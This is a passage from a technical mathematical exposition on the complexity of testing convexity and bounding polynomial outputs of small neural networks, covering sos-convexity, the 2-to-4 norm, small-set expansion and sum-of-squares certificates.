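Naum Shor asked how hard it is to decide whether a quartic is convex, and the question appeared in 1992 on a list of seven open problems in numerical optimization. Ahmadi and colleagues answered it with a reduction from biquadratic forms. These are polynomials in two groups of variables,

b(x; y) = Σ α_ijkl x_i x_j y_k y_l,

that are quadratic in x for fixed y and quadratic in y for fixed x.

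Deciding whether a biquadratic form is nonnegative is strongly NP-hard. Ahmadi and colleagues credit a short proof to Ling, Nie, Qi and Ye, who used the Motzkin–Straus theorem. One way to carry it out is to take a graph and a number k and set

b(x; y) = (k − 1)‖x‖²‖y‖² − 2k Σ_edges x_i x_j y_i y_j.

Let w_i = |x_i y_i|. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Σ w_i ≤ ‖x‖‖y‖. The Motzkin–Straus theorem then gives 2 Σ_edges w_i w_j ≤ (1 − 1/ω)‖x‖²‖y‖², where ω is the size of the largest clique, and some choice of x = y attains equality. So b is nonnegative exactly when ω ≤ k.

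For a quartic form p, yᵀH(x)y is itself biquadratic, so it may look as if hardness follows at once. But most biquadratic forms do not come from a Hessian. Third derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation, so the derivative of H₁₁ with respect to x₂ must equal the derivative of H₁₂ with respect to x₁. The reduction gets around this by treating x and y together as the 2n inputs of one new quartic. Let γ be the largest absolute value of a coefficient in any of the mixed derivatives ∂²b/∂x_i∂y_j, and define

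f(x, y) = b(x; y) + ½n²γ (Σ_i x_i⁴ + Σ_{i<j} x_i²x_j² + Σ_i y_i⁴ + Σ_{i<j} y_i²y_j²).

Then f is convex exactly when b is nonnegative.

Suppose first that b(x̄; ȳ) is negative for some x̄ and ȳ. At the point (x̄, 0), the second derivative of b in the direction (0, ȳ) is 2b(x̄; ȳ), which is negative. The correction adds nothing to this, because its terms in y have degree 4 and their second derivatives are zero at y = 0. The second derivative of f is therefore also negative, so f is not convex.

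Now suppose that b is never negative. The second derivative of f at (x, y) in a direction (r, s) contains 2b(x; s) + 2b(r; y), which is nonnegative by assumption. The mixed derivatives of b add terms of the form ±2β r_k x_i s_l y_j with 0 ≤ β ≤ γ, and these may be negative. The correction adds n²γ(‖r‖²‖x‖² + ‖s‖²‖y‖²) and some further squares. Each mixed term combines with two of the squares in this sum:

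βr_k²x_i² + βs_l²y_j² ± 2βr_k x_i s_l y_j = β(r_k x_i ± s_l y_j)².

Each square, such as r_k²x_i², is needed at most n² times, once for each choice of j and l, so the correction is large enough. The second derivative is therefore never negative, so f is convex.

The coefficients of f stay small, so deciding convexity is strongly NP-hard. Two bilinear layers without biases compute f for the clique form above. The first outputs every x_i², y_i² and x_i y_i, and the second multiplies them. Adding the dth power of a new input to f extends the result to every even degree d above 4.

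### Stronger and weaker properties

Some uses need a property stronger than convexity, such as strict convexity, which makes a minimiser unique. Others need only a weaker one, such as pseudoconvexity, which still guarantees that every point with zero gradient is a global minimum. Ahmadi and colleagues classified five such properties by the polynomial's degree.

| Property | Meaning | Degree 2 | Odd degree, 3 or more |
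|---|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | H(x) − mI is positive semidefinite for all x, for some fixed m > 0 | Are all eigenvalues of Q positive? | Never holds |
| Strict convexity | The graph lies strictly below every chord | Are all eigenvalues of Q positive? | Never holds |
| Convexity | H(x) is positive semidefinite for all x | Is Q positive semidefinite? | Never holds |
| Pseudoconvexity | f(y) ≥ f(x) whenever ∇f(x)ᵀ(y − x) ≥ 0 | Same as convexity | Polynomial time |
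| Quasiconvexity | The set where f ≤ α is convex, for every α | Same as convexity | Polynomial time |

For even degrees from 4 upwards, testing any of the five properties is strongly NP-hard. At degree 4, the hardness of testing convexity carries over to strict and strong convexity by adding ½‖x‖² to a quartic form p. If p is convex, the sum is strongly convex. If p has negative curvature at some point, scaling that point away from the origin makes the curvature arbitrarily negative, so the added term cannot offset it and the sum is not convex. Quasiconvexity and pseudoconvexity are hard to test because they are equivalent to convexity for forms of even degree.

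Quasiconvexity and pseudoconvexity are easy to test in odd degree because few polynomials have either property. If an odd-degree polynomial p is quasiconvex, the sets p ≤ α and p ≥ α are both convex, so each is a half-space, and the boundaries for different α are parallel. Hence p(x) = h(ξᵀx) for some vector ξ and a one-variable polynomial h that only rises or only falls. To test for this, one checks that the components of the gradient are constant multiples of one another, reads off ξ, recovers h from d + 1 values of p and compares coefficients. Pseudoconvexity also requires that the derivative of h has no real root, so x³ + x is pseudoconvex but x³ is only quasiconvex. A network with either property ranks its inputs exactly as a linear function does, so few trained networks will have it.

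### Convexity on a box

An odd-degree polynomial can be convex on part of the space, as x³ is for x ≥ 0. For verification near a test input, convexity on a region around that input is more relevant than convexity everywhere, but testing for it is hard from degree 3 upwards. Ahmadi and Hall (2018), in *On the Complexity of Detecting Convexity over a Box*, proved that testing whether a cubic is convex over a box is strongly NP-hard.

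Their proof starts from a matrix with a fixed block C, a last column x and a constant m in the corner. This matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when xᵀC⁻¹x ≤ m. They choose C so that the size of the largest cut in a graph can be computed from the maximum of xᵀC⁻¹x over the box. They then build a cubic with n + 1 more inputs whose Hessian contains this matrix, and add squared terms to the cubic to control the Hessian's other entries.

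For cubics the problem is also in coNP. Each entry of H is a linear function of x plus a constant, so if H is positive semidefinite at every corner of the box, it is positive semidefinite throughout. If the polynomial is not convex on the box, then H has a negative eigenvalue at some corner, and that corner is a short proof of non-convexity. With ten inputs, one can check all 1,024 corners.

A cruder test works for small boxes. Let the box have centre a and half-width ε, and let H_i be the derivative of H with respect to input i, which is a constant matrix for a cubic. The cubic is convex on the box if the smallest eigenvalue of H(a) is at least ε times the sum, over all i, of the largest absolute eigenvalue of H_i. The test takes n + 1 eigenvalue computations, but it can fail on boxes where the cubic is convex.

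### Sos-convexity, a sufficient test

A polynomial is sos-convex if yᵀH(x)y is a sum of squares of polynomials in x and y. Such a sum certifies convexity, and a semidefinite program can search for one. The two identities for p_c above are examples.

One could also test whether the expression from the chord inequality, ½p(x) + ½p(y) − p(½x + ½y), or the one from the tangent inequality, p(y) − p(x) − ∇p(x)ᵀ(y − x), is a sum of squares. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2011), in *A Complete Characterization of the Gap between Convexity and SOS-Convexity*, proved that if either of these or the Hessian expression is a sum of squares, then all three are. The Hessian version needs the least computation because the polynomials being squared contain only terms that are linear in y. For a quartic form in ten inputs, its semidefinite program has a matrix with 100 rows, compared with 210 for the other two. For the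 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the matrix would have 614,656 rows, which is far too large to solve without further structure. *Polyconvexity with Moments and Sums of Squares* (2026) starts from the tangent version and extends the approach to polyconvexity, a weaker property than convexity.

Sos-convexity also makes minimisation easier. Jean Lasserre proved in 2008 that the simplest sum-of-squares relaxation gives the exact minimum of an sos-convex polynomial. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and Zhang use this result in a higher-order Newton method, which *Further analysis and extension of the higher-order Newton method* (2026) develops further. At each step, the method adds a term to a Taylor polynomial to make it sos-convex, then minimises the result by solving a semidefinite program. Slot and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody has examined whether these programs can always be solved in polynomial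 time.

### Convex polynomials that fail the test

Ahmadi and Parrilo determined when convexity and sos-convexity coincide. For polynomials in general, the two properties coincide only if there is one input, the degree is 2, or the polynomial is a quartic in two inputs. For forms, they coincide only if there are two inputs, the degree is 2, or the form is a quartic in three inputs. The test is therefore exact for a two-layer network with at most two inputs, or three if it has no biases. The cases where convexity and sos-convexity coincide are the same ones in which, by a theorem David Hilbert proved in 1888, every nonnegative polynomial or form is a sum of squares. Ahmadi and Parrilo know of no common reason for the two results, since their question concerns polynomials in twice as many variables.

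The hardness reduction also produces counterexamples, because f is sos-convex exactly when b is a sum of squares. Man-Duen Choi found a biquadratic form in 1975 that is nonnegative but not a sum of squares:

b(x; y) = x₁²y₁² + x₂²y₂² + x₃²y₃² + 2(x₂²y₁² + x₃²y₂² + x₁²y₃²) − 2(x₁x₂y₁y₂ + x₁x₃y₁y₃ + x₂x₃y₂y₃).

Ahmadi and Parrilo constructed, without a computer, a six-variable quartic that is convex but not sos-convex, ‖x‖⁴ + ‖y‖⁴ + ½b(x; y). Its second derivative at the point (x, 0) in the direction (0, s) is b(x; s), so a sum-of-squares decomposition of the Hessian would give one for b, which is not a sum of squares.

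Naskar and Singh (2026), in *Convexity and SOS-Convexity of Sum of Separable and Biquadratic Quartic Polynomials*, report another six-variable example, the sum of the inputs' fourth powers plus a tenth of a biquadratic form. This biquadratic form is a sum of squares, so the argument from Choi's form does not apply. They also state that convexity implies sos-convexity for such quartics when one of the two groups of variables has only two variables. Their proof of this is less convincing, because they consider the possible cross terms one at a time and say little about combinations of them.

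A polynomial that fails the test can sometimes still be proved convex. For one of their computer-generated examples, a form of degree 6 in three variables, Ahmadi and Parrilo proved convexity by showing that (x₁² + x₂²) · yᵀH(x)y is a sum of squares. The multiplier is positive except where x₁ = x₂ = 0, so the Hessian form is nonnegative everywhere else, and by continuity it is nonnegative there too. This method requires solving a larger semidefinite program.

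### Convex forms that are not sums of squares

Every convex form p of even degree is nonnegative, because p(−x) = p(x) and convexity on the segment from −x to x gives p(x) ≥ p(0) = 0. Sos-convex forms are always sums of squares, and in 2007 Pablo Parrilo asked whether all convex forms are too.

Grigoriy Blekherman showed that a convex form need not be a sum of squares. For every even degree from 4 upwards, he compared the volumes of suitable slices of the set of convex forms and the set of sums of squares, and found that the convex slice is larger when there are enough variables. The proof gives no example, and for quartics it applies only with at least 27,179,089,915 variables.

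Saunderson (2021), in *A convex form that is not a sum of squares*, gave the first explicit example, a quartic in 272 variables. It uses the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system in which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality still holds. For two vectors x and y of 17 octonions each, the form is

q(x, y) = ‖x‖²‖y‖² − |⟨x, y⟩|² + ¼(‖x‖² + ‖y‖²)².

Blekherman also proved that a quartic form is convex if its largest value on the unit sphere is at most twice its smallest. This form's values there range from ¼ to ½, so it is convex. The same criterion applies to a two-layer network without biases, although few trained networks will have outputs that vary so little on a sphere.

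Saunderson showed that q is not a sum of squares by using its symmetries to reduce the question to three linear equations in eight nonnegative unknowns. The constants in these equations are ¼, 64 and 128. Multiplying the equations by 252, 3 and −2 and adding them gives −1 on one side and a sum of nonnegative terms on the other, so the equations have no solution. A solution does exist with 16 octonions per vector instead of 17.

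For this form, the sum-of-squares relaxation without constraints gives no lower bound. If q − γ were a sum of squares for some constant γ, its degree-4 part, q, would also be a sum of squares, which it is not. Yet the true minimum is 0, which follows directly from convexity.

Nobody knows the smallest number of variables in which a convex quartic form can fail to be a sum of squares, but it is between 5 and 272. Bachir El Khadir proved in *On Sum of Squares Representation of Convex Forms and Generalized Cauchy-Schwarz Inequalities* (2019) that four variables are not enough. As of August 2025, it was still not known in general for which degrees and numbers of variables every convex form is a sum of squares, according to *Non-negative polynomials without hyperbolic certificates of non-negativity* (2025).

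## Settling for an approximate maximum

Finding the exact maximum of a quartic output on a sphere is NP-hard, but a safety claim often needs only an upper bound that is not too far above the maximum. On a simplex, polynomial-time methods can bound the maximum to within any fixed percentage of the output's range, but on a sphere, the best known polynomial-time guarantees for quartics get worse as the number of inputs grows.

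Most of the research concerns the quartics that two layers of squares compute. Their maximum is the fourth power of a matrix's 2-to-4 norm, and nobody knows whether approximating this norm within a constant factor is NP-hard. The strongest evidence that this approximation takes more than polynomial time relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, but the evidence still holds under a weaker one.

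### Error relative to the maximum or to the range

Let p_max and p_min be the largest and smallest values of an output p on the domain, and let u be a certified upper bound. One measure of the bound's quality is the ratio u/p_max, which makes sense only if p_max is positive. The factor of 1.14 for Max-Cut is such a ratio. The other measure is (u − p_max)/(p_max − p_min), the amount by which u exceeds the maximum as a fraction of the range.

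Suppose an output ranges from −99 to 1 and the certified bound is 6. The ratio of the bound to the maximum is 6, but the bound exceeds the maximum by only 5% of the range. Adding a bias of 99 to the output lowers the ratio to 1.05 and leaves the excess at 5%.

The semidefinite bound for inputs of plus or minus one looks very different under the two measures. For a quadratic form with zero diagonal, its ratio can be of order log n. Relative to the range, its error is at most a constant. To see this, let U and L be the semidefinite upper and lower bounds on xᵀQx. The multipliers for L form a diagonal matrix D with trace L for which Q − D is positive semidefinite. At every corner xᵀDx = L, so Nesterov's 2/π argument, applied to Q − D, gives

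p_max ≥ L + (2/π)(U − L).

Applying the same argument to −Q gives p_min ≤ U − (2/π)(U − L). Subtracting this from the lower bound on p_max gives p_max − p_min ≥ (4/π − 1)(U − L), so the certified interval is at most 3.7 times as wide as the true one. The ratio U/p_max can be large only when p_min is much further from zero than p_max.

### The simplex and the hypercube

The simplex is the set of nonnegative vectors whose entries sum to 1. If the input is a unit vector and a network's first layer squares each entry, the vector z of hidden values lies on the simplex. The two-layer networks that encode copositivity therefore compute a quadratic form f(z) = zᵀMz on the simplex.

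To approximate the minimum of f, it is enough to try the points whose entries are multiples of 1/k. Let z be a true minimiser. Draw k coordinates independently with probabilities z₁, …, z_n, and let x_i be the fraction of draws that pick coordinate i. The average of f(x) is

(1 − 1/k) f_min + (1/k) Σ_i z_i M_ii.

Each M_ii is the value of f at a corner of the simplex, so it is at most f_max. Some grid point therefore has a value within (f_max − f_min)/k of the minimum. For fixed k, the number of grid points is polynomial in n. Etienne de Klerk, Monique Laurent and Pablo Parrilo proved in 2006 that the grid also gives an approximation scheme for polynomials of any fixed degree.

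The best grid point is only a candidate, and a proof needs a bound from below. One can get it from an old idea of George Pólya's. Multiply out

(z₁ + … + z_n)^(k−2) · (f(z) − γ(z₁ + … + z_n)²).

If no coefficient is negative, then f ≥ γ on the simplex. Comparing coefficients shows that the largest γ that passes this test is within (f_max − f_min)/(k − 1) of the minimum. For the five-cycle, f(z) = zᵀ(I + A)z has minimum ½, and checking 1,001 coefficients at k = 10 certifies that f ≥ 4/9. With 100 inputs, certifying the minimum to within 10% of f_max − f_min can require about 4 × 10¹⁴ coefficients.

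Such a scheme doesn't contradict the NP-hardness of copositivity, because the minimum can be tiny compared with the range. For a graph whose largest independent set has size α, the minimum of f is 1/α and the maximum is 1, so an estimate of the minimum with an error of 0.1 can't separate α = 20 from α = 1,000. Approximating the minimum to within a good ratio is hard in general, because it would approximate α to within the same ratio. As Ghosh (2025) recalls in *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies*, approximating α is hard even within a factor of n^(1−ε), for any ε > 0.

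On the hypercube, unless P = NP, no approximation scheme exists for error measured relative to either the maximum or the range. The Max-Cut form has a minimum of zero, reached when all inputs are equal, so its range equals its maximum. Guaranteeing a ratio below 1.14 is NP-hard, so guaranteeing a small error relative to the range is also NP-hard.

### Quartic forms on a sphere

A crude bound for any quartic form p needs only eigenvalues. For each pair of inputs i and j, the second derivative ∂²p/∂x_i∂x_j is a quadratic form. Find the largest absolute eigenvalue among the symmetric matrices of all these forms, and let μ be that number divided by 12. Then on the unit sphere

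μ ≤ max |p| ≤ nμ.

To prove this, let T be the symmetric four-way tensor with p(x) = T(x, x, x, x), and let e_i be the i-th unit vector. The second derivative of p with respect to x_i and x_j is 12 T(e_i, e_j, x, x). By Banach's theorem, the value of |T| at any four unit vectors, even different ones, is at most the maximum of |p| over unit vectors, which gives the first inequality. For the second, p(x) is the sum of x_i x_j T(e_i, e_j, x, x) over all i and j, so |p(x)| is at most μ(|x₁| + … + |x_n|)², which is at most μn when x is a unit vector.

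For x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, μ is 1, so the certified bound is 2, but the true maximum is 1. For 784 inputs, the method takes 307,720 eigenvalue computations, and the bound can be up to 784 times the true maximum.

The eigenvalue computation treats two of the four factors in each term exactly, and each of the other two costs a factor of √n. For degree d, the same argument loses n^(d/2−1). Vijay Bhattiprolu, Mrinalkanti Ghosh and colleagues showed in 2017 how to trade time for accuracy. In time n^O(q), their method approximates max |p| within a factor of order

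(n/q)^(d/2−1).

They first reduce p to polynomials in which no variable has a power above 1, a step they call weak decoupling. They then "fold" the polynomial by grouping its terms so that the coefficients are themselves simple polynomials, such as quadratic forms, that are easy to maximise. Without folding, the exponent would be d/2. *An Argmax Principle for Sum-of-Squares Relaxations on the Sphere* (Jeronimo, Wu and Xu, 2026) gives a shorter proof of the same guarantee.

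For a quartic, the approximation factor is of order n/q. A constant factor requires q proportional to n, which takes n^O(n) time, no better than exhaustive search over a fine grid. Setting q = √n gives a factor of √n in n^O(√n) time. The guarantee relates the true maximum to the value of the level-q sum-of-squares relaxation, which is a semidefinite program. For n = 784 inputs and q = 8, this program's matrix has about 16 billion rows, although Ghosh's algorithms find their approximation without solving the program.

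Some quartics allow better factors. Ghosh gives √(n/q) if all the coefficients are nonnegative, and √(m/q) if the polynomial has only m terms.

All these guarantees concern |p|. To bound p_max alone, we can subtract p(x₀)‖x‖⁴ from p for some unit input x₀, which shifts p by a constant on the unit sphere. The shifted polynomial's largest absolute value is at most the range of p on the sphere. Adding p(x₀) back to its bound therefore gives a bound on p_max that is too high by at most the guaranteed factor times that range.

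### The 2-to-4 norm as the maximum of a network

Let A be a matrix with m rows a₁, …, a_m and n columns. Its 2-to-4 norm is the largest 4-norm of Ax over unit vectors x, so

‖A‖⁴ = max Σ_i ⟨a_i, x⟩⁴ over the unit sphere,

where ‖A‖ stands for the 2-to-4 norm. The sum is the output of a network with two layers of squares. The first layer has W = V = A and computes ⟨a_i, x⟩², and the second squares these values before the output adds them up. The sum is also the squared length of the first layer's output vector, so ‖A‖² is the spectral norm of that layer's interaction tensor. Barak, Brandão and colleagues (2012) list several such reformulations in *Hypercontractivity, Sum-of-Squares Proofs, and their Applications*.

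The norm measures how much of the hidden activity an input can concentrate in a few units. A unit vector spread evenly over k entries has fourth powers that sum to 1/k, so the sum is largest for spiky vectors. For example, take n = 2 and the four rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Multiplying out gives

Σ_i ⟨a_i, x⟩⁴ = 1.5(x₁² + x₂²)²,

so every unit input gives 1.5 and none is spikier than another.

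Hölder's inequality gives a quick upper bound of σ²r² on the sum of fourth powers, where σ is the largest singular value of A and r is the length of its longest row. In the example, this bound is 2. Barak and colleagues showed how to get within εσ²r² of the true maximum in time n^O(log n/ε²). Hopkins and Tiegel (2026) report in *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2 → q Norm* that a later method needs only n^O(1/ε²), which is polynomial for fixed ε. But σ²r² can be far larger than the maximum, and then the estimate can still be off by a large factor.

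A bound on the ratio comes from the n² × n² matrix

S = Σ_i (a_i ⊗ a_i)(a_i ⊗ a_i)ᵀ,

where a ⊗ a lists all products of two entries of a. The output equals (x ⊗ x)ᵀS(x ⊗ x), so the largest eigenvalue of S is an upper bound. To see how loose it can be, rearrange the top eigenvector into a symmetric n × n matrix Y. Let y₁, …, y_n be the eigenvectors of Y, and ν₁, …, ν_n its eigenvalues, whose squares sum to 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

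(aᵀYa)² = (Σ_k ν_k⟨a, y_k⟩²)² ≤ Σ_k ⟨a, y_k⟩⁴

for each row a. Adding up the rows, the largest eigenvalue of S is at most the sum of the network's outputs at y₁, …, y_n. One of these inputs therefore attains at least 1/n of the bound.

A method by Guth, Maldague and Urschel, combined with a way to discard redundant rows, reduced the factor from n to n^(2/3). Hopkins and Tiegel then reduced it to √n, which they state as n^(1/8) for the norm itself. For 784 inputs, the three factors are 784, 85 and 28. Hopkins and Tiegel's algorithm also returns an input that attains the guarantee, in time of order m²n² + mn³, or about 8 × 10¹¹ operations for 784 inputs and 784 rows. A separate sum-of-squares proof certifies the upper bound with the same factor, but finding it requires solving a large semidefinite program.

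Much better approximations may be possible. Hopkins and Tiegel point out that no known result rules out polynomial-time algorithms that approximate the maximum within a factor of n^ε for every ε > 0.

### A constant factor in subexponential time

Barak and colleagues consider a subspace of dimension D in m-dimensional space, such as the set of all vectors Ax, where m is the number of rows of A. They ask whether the subspace contains a unit vector whose entries, raised to the fourth power, sum to at least C/m. This is C times the sum for a unit vector whose entries all have the same magnitude. For some thresholds, they can decide this in time of order exp(√m).

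*Sum-of-squares proofs and the quest toward optimal algorithms* (2014) explains why large subspaces always contain such vectors. Let P be the projection matrix onto the subspace. Its diagonal entries add up to D, so some entry P_ii is at least D/m. The i-th column of P, scaled to length 1, lies in the subspace and has √P_ii as its i-th entry. The fourth powers of its entries therefore sum to at least D²/m².

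If D ≥ √(Cm), this sum is at least C/m and the answer is yes. If D is smaller, the algorithm searches a fine grid on the unit sphere of the subspace. The number of grid points is exponential in D, so it is exp(O(√m)) for fixed C and accuracy.

Jeronimo and colleagues turned this yes-or-no test into an approximation within a factor of 1 + ε for any projection matrix, using sum-of-squares relaxations of degree O(√m/ε). Solving such a relaxation gives numbers that look like averages of products of inputs under some probability distribution. The researchers choose the unit vector u in the subspace that maximises the "average" of ⟨x, u⟩^(2k) for a large k. They then give more weight to inputs aligned with u, which concentrates the solution around u, so u nearly attains the bound.

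The method is far from practical, since with m = 784, a relaxation of degree √m = 28 has a matrix with about 4 × 10²⁹ rows. It also has no advantage over searching the sphere of inputs directly when a layer has far more units than inputs, because that search takes time exponential in n, and √m exceeds n once m exceeds n².

### What the hardness reduction requires

Barak and colleagues proved two hardness results by translating a 3SAT formula with N variables and O(N) clauses into a matrix. If the formula has a solution, the matrix's norm is at least some number. Otherwise, the norm is smaller than that number by a known factor.

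In the first translation, the matrix has polynomial size and the norms in the two cases differ by a factor of about 1 + 1/N, up to logarithms. It is therefore NP-hard to approximate the norm with an error that shrinks as a suitable power of the dimension. An approximation within a factor of 2, or even 1.01, is much too coarse to distinguish the two cases.

The second translation separates the cases by any chosen factor ρ, but the matrix is much larger. The number of rows is

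M = exp(√N · polylog(N) · log ρ),

where polylog(N) is a fixed power of log N. The square root comes from quantum proof systems, in which two unentangled states of about √N qubits each can prove that a formula has a solution. Describing such a state takes exponentially many numbers. The factor log ρ comes from tensor products. The norm of A ⊗ A is the square of the norm of A, so taking a k-fold product raises both the gap and the size to the k-th power.

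A polynomial-time algorithm that approximated the norm within a constant factor would therefore solve 3SAT in time exp(√N · polylog(N)). A slower algorithm, running in time M^((log M)^δ), would solve it in about exp(N^((1+δ)/2)), which is still subexponential if δ < 1. Barak and colleagues also let the factor grow with M. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they concluded that no algorithm with this running time achieves a factor of exp((log M)^ε) if 2ε + δ < 1. The hypothesis, from 1999, states that 3SAT takes time at least 2^(cN) for some constant c > 0.

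### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a faster algorithm on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with another. An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm without human input, and Anthropic formalised the result in Lean. Both algorithms even count the solutions. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give their running time as

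2^O(N log log N/√(log N)).

The lower bound on approximating the 2-to-4 norm therefore rests on a refuted hypothesis. The translation from formulas to matrices doesn't depend on that hypothesis, however, and still turns a fast approximation into a fast algorithm for 3SAT. For a formula with a million variables, √N is 1,000, while the new algorithms' exponent is about 970,000, ignoring hidden constants and taking logarithms to base 2. A polynomial-time constant-factor approximation would thus be a far larger advance on 3SAT than the one that refuted the hypothesis.

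The new algorithms also make no difference to formulas of realistic size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that its algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. The algorithms don't help to approximate norms either, because the translation only turns formulas into matrices.

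Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt formulated in 1990. They prove it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^(N^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict it, since their exponent grows faster than N^(1−ε) for every such ε. Karthik and Minzer (2026), in *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds under Almost ETH for Approximating Euclidean k-means*, already use the same assumption for clustering problems.

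Many lower bounds become slightly weaker under this hypothesis, because it is too coarse to account for logarithmic factors in the exponent. The bound for the 2-to-4 norm still holds for its full range of parameters, because whenever 2ε + δ < 1, the resulting algorithm for 3SAT would have an exponent of at most N^c for some constant c < 1, which the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out. Barak and colleagues noted in 2012 that a weaker assumption would suffice. Neither hypothesis excludes a constant-factor approximation in time M^O(log M), because the resulting algorithm for 3SAT would be slower than exhaustive search.

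### Small-set expansion

A second argument for hardness uses a conjecture about graphs, the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis, which Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer proposed in 2010. In a graph where every vertex has the same number of neighbours, the expansion of a set of vertices is the fraction of edge ends in the set whose edges leave it. The hypothesis states that for every η > 0 there is a small fraction δ for which it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs in which some set containing a fraction δ of the vertices has expansion at most η from graphs in which every set of that size has expansion at least 1 − η.

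Barak and colleagues connected this to the 2-to-4 norm. Let G be the adjacency matrix of a graph with m vertices, divided by the number of neighbours, and let P project onto the eigenvectors of G with eigenvalue at least λ. Suppose every unit vector w in that subspace has fourth powers that sum to at most C/m. Take a set of δm vertices, and let v be the unit vector that is constant on the set and zero elsewhere. The fraction of edge ends whose edges stay inside the set is

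vᵀGv ≤ ‖Pv‖² + λ.

The length of Pv is ⟨v, w⟩ for some unit vector w in the subspace. By Hölder's inequality, this length is at most (δm)^¼ (C/m)^¼ = (Cδ)^¼, so the expansion is at least 1 − λ − √(Cδ). With C = 10, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, every such set has at least 80% of its edges leaving it.

Barak and colleagues also proved a converse, that the norm of P is bounded if all small sets expand well enough. Deciding whether a graph has a small set with low expansion therefore amounts to looking for a spiky vector in a subspace. If P ≠ NP, a good enough approximation of the norm would refute the hypothesis. Their exp(√m) algorithm gives another proof that small-set expansion has a subexponential algorithm.

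The hypothesis is unsettled. In November 2026, *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) and *Two (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithms for Minimum Spanning Tree Interdiction* (2026) both still assumed it. It implies the Unique Games theorem, but no reduction in the other direction is known, so the proof of that theorem doesn't settle it. A related hypothesis concerned covering the edges of graphs whose small sets have almost as many neighbours as possible. Karthik and Minzer report that ChatGPT disproved it for the parameters that mattered, using the Goemans–Williamson algorithm for Max-Cut.

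### Whether a constant factor is NP-hard

Nobody has proved, without such hypotheses, that approximating the 2-to-4 norm within a constant factor is NP-hard. In May 2026, Hopkins and Tiegel listed NP-hardness only for errors that shrink as the matrix grows. No title in the *OpenAI Math Collection* of October 2026 mentions the norm or small-set expansion.

Two related problems are known to be hard. The p-to-q norm of a matrix A is the largest ratio of the q-norm of Ax to the p-norm of x over nonzero vectors x. Ghosh shows that if p < q and 2 lies outside the interval [p, q], approximating this norm is hard even within a factor that grows almost as fast as a power of n, unless every problem in NP has a randomised algorithm with running time 2^polylog(n). This covers the 3-to-4 norm but not the 2-to-4 norm. *Inapproximability of Finding Sparse Vectors in Codes, Subspaces, and Lattices* (Bhattiprolu,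 Guruswami and colleagues, 2024) proves that finding the nonzero vector with the fewest nonzero entries in a subspace is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor, under randomised reductions. That problem depends only on the number of nonzero entries, whereas the 4-norm can also be large for vectors with many small entries and a few large ones.

The subexponential algorithms limit which reductions could prove NP-hardness. Suppose a polynomial-time reduction turned 3SAT formulas of size s into projection matrices with s^b rows and a constant gap between the two cases. The algorithm of Jeronimo and colleagues would then solve 3SAT in time exp(s^(b/2)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the matrices must therefore have roughly s² rows or more.

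## Proving nonnegativity with sums of squares

The hardness results don't rule out a short proof that a particular network's output p is nonnegative. The most common way to look for one is to try to write p as a sum of squares, p = q₁² + … + q_k². Writing c − p as a sum of squares proves the bound p ≤ c.

The search for a sum-of-squares proof can fail because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, or because the semidefinite program used to find the squares is too large to solve.

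### Finding the squares with a semidefinite program

A sum of squares has even degree, so let p have degree 2d. The procedure has four steps.

1. List all products of inputs of degree at most d, called monomials, in a vector m(x). If p is a form, the monomials of degree exactly d are enough.
2. Write p(x) = m(x)ᵀGm(x) with an unknown symmetric matrix G, called a Gram matrix. Comparing coefficients gives linear equations in the entries of G.
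3. Solve the semidefinite program that looks for a positive semidefinite G satisfying these equations.
4. Factor G as BᵀB. The entries of Bm(x) are the polynomials q₁, …, q_k.

The search covers every sum of squares Σ q_i(x)² with q_i(x) = v_iᵀm(x), because each one comes from the positive semidefinite matrix G = Σ v_iv_iᵀ. Parrilo built a general proof method on this connection in *Semidefinite programming relaxations for semialgebraic problems*.

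For a quadratic form, m(x) is x and G is the matrix Q, so the procedure reduces to the eigenvalue test. From degree 4 upwards, G is not unique, because different pairs of monomials can have the same product. For example, x₁² · x₂² equals (x₁x₂) · (x₁x₂).

Blekherman and Wesner (2021), in *Lectures on Nonnegative Polynomials and Sums of Squares*, work through a quartic that two bilinear layers can compute from one input and a constant:

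p(x) = 1 + x + 3x² − x³ + x⁴.

With m(x) = (1, x, x²), the five coefficients fix all but one of the six entries of G. Call the free entry a. Then

G = [ 1  ½  a ; ½  3 − 2a  −½ ; a  −½  1 ].

Its determinant is (a + 1)(2a² − 5a + 5/2), and G is positive semidefinite exactly when a lies between −1 and (5 − √5)/4 ≈ 0.69. Choosing a = −1 gives

p(x) = (1 + ½x − x²)² + (19/4)x².

To find a lower bound on p, one replaces p with p − γ and maximises γ in the same program. Here the maximum is γ ≈ 0.9214, which is the true minimum of p and occurs near x = −0.153.

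### Nonnegative polynomials that are not sums of squares

According to Blekherman and Wesner, Hermann Minkowski claimed at his doctoral defence, where David Hilbert was an examiner, that some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. Three years later, in 1888, Hilbert proved the theorem already mentioned in connection with convexity: nonnegative polynomials are always sums of squares only if there is one variable, the degree is 2, or there are two variables and the degree is 4. Forms may have one more variable. The sum-of-squares test is therefore exact for the same networks as the test for sos-convexity.

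Hilbert's proof gave no example of a nonnegative polynomial that is not a sum of squares. Theodore Motzkin published the first one in 1967, without knowing that anyone was looking for it:

h(x, y) = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

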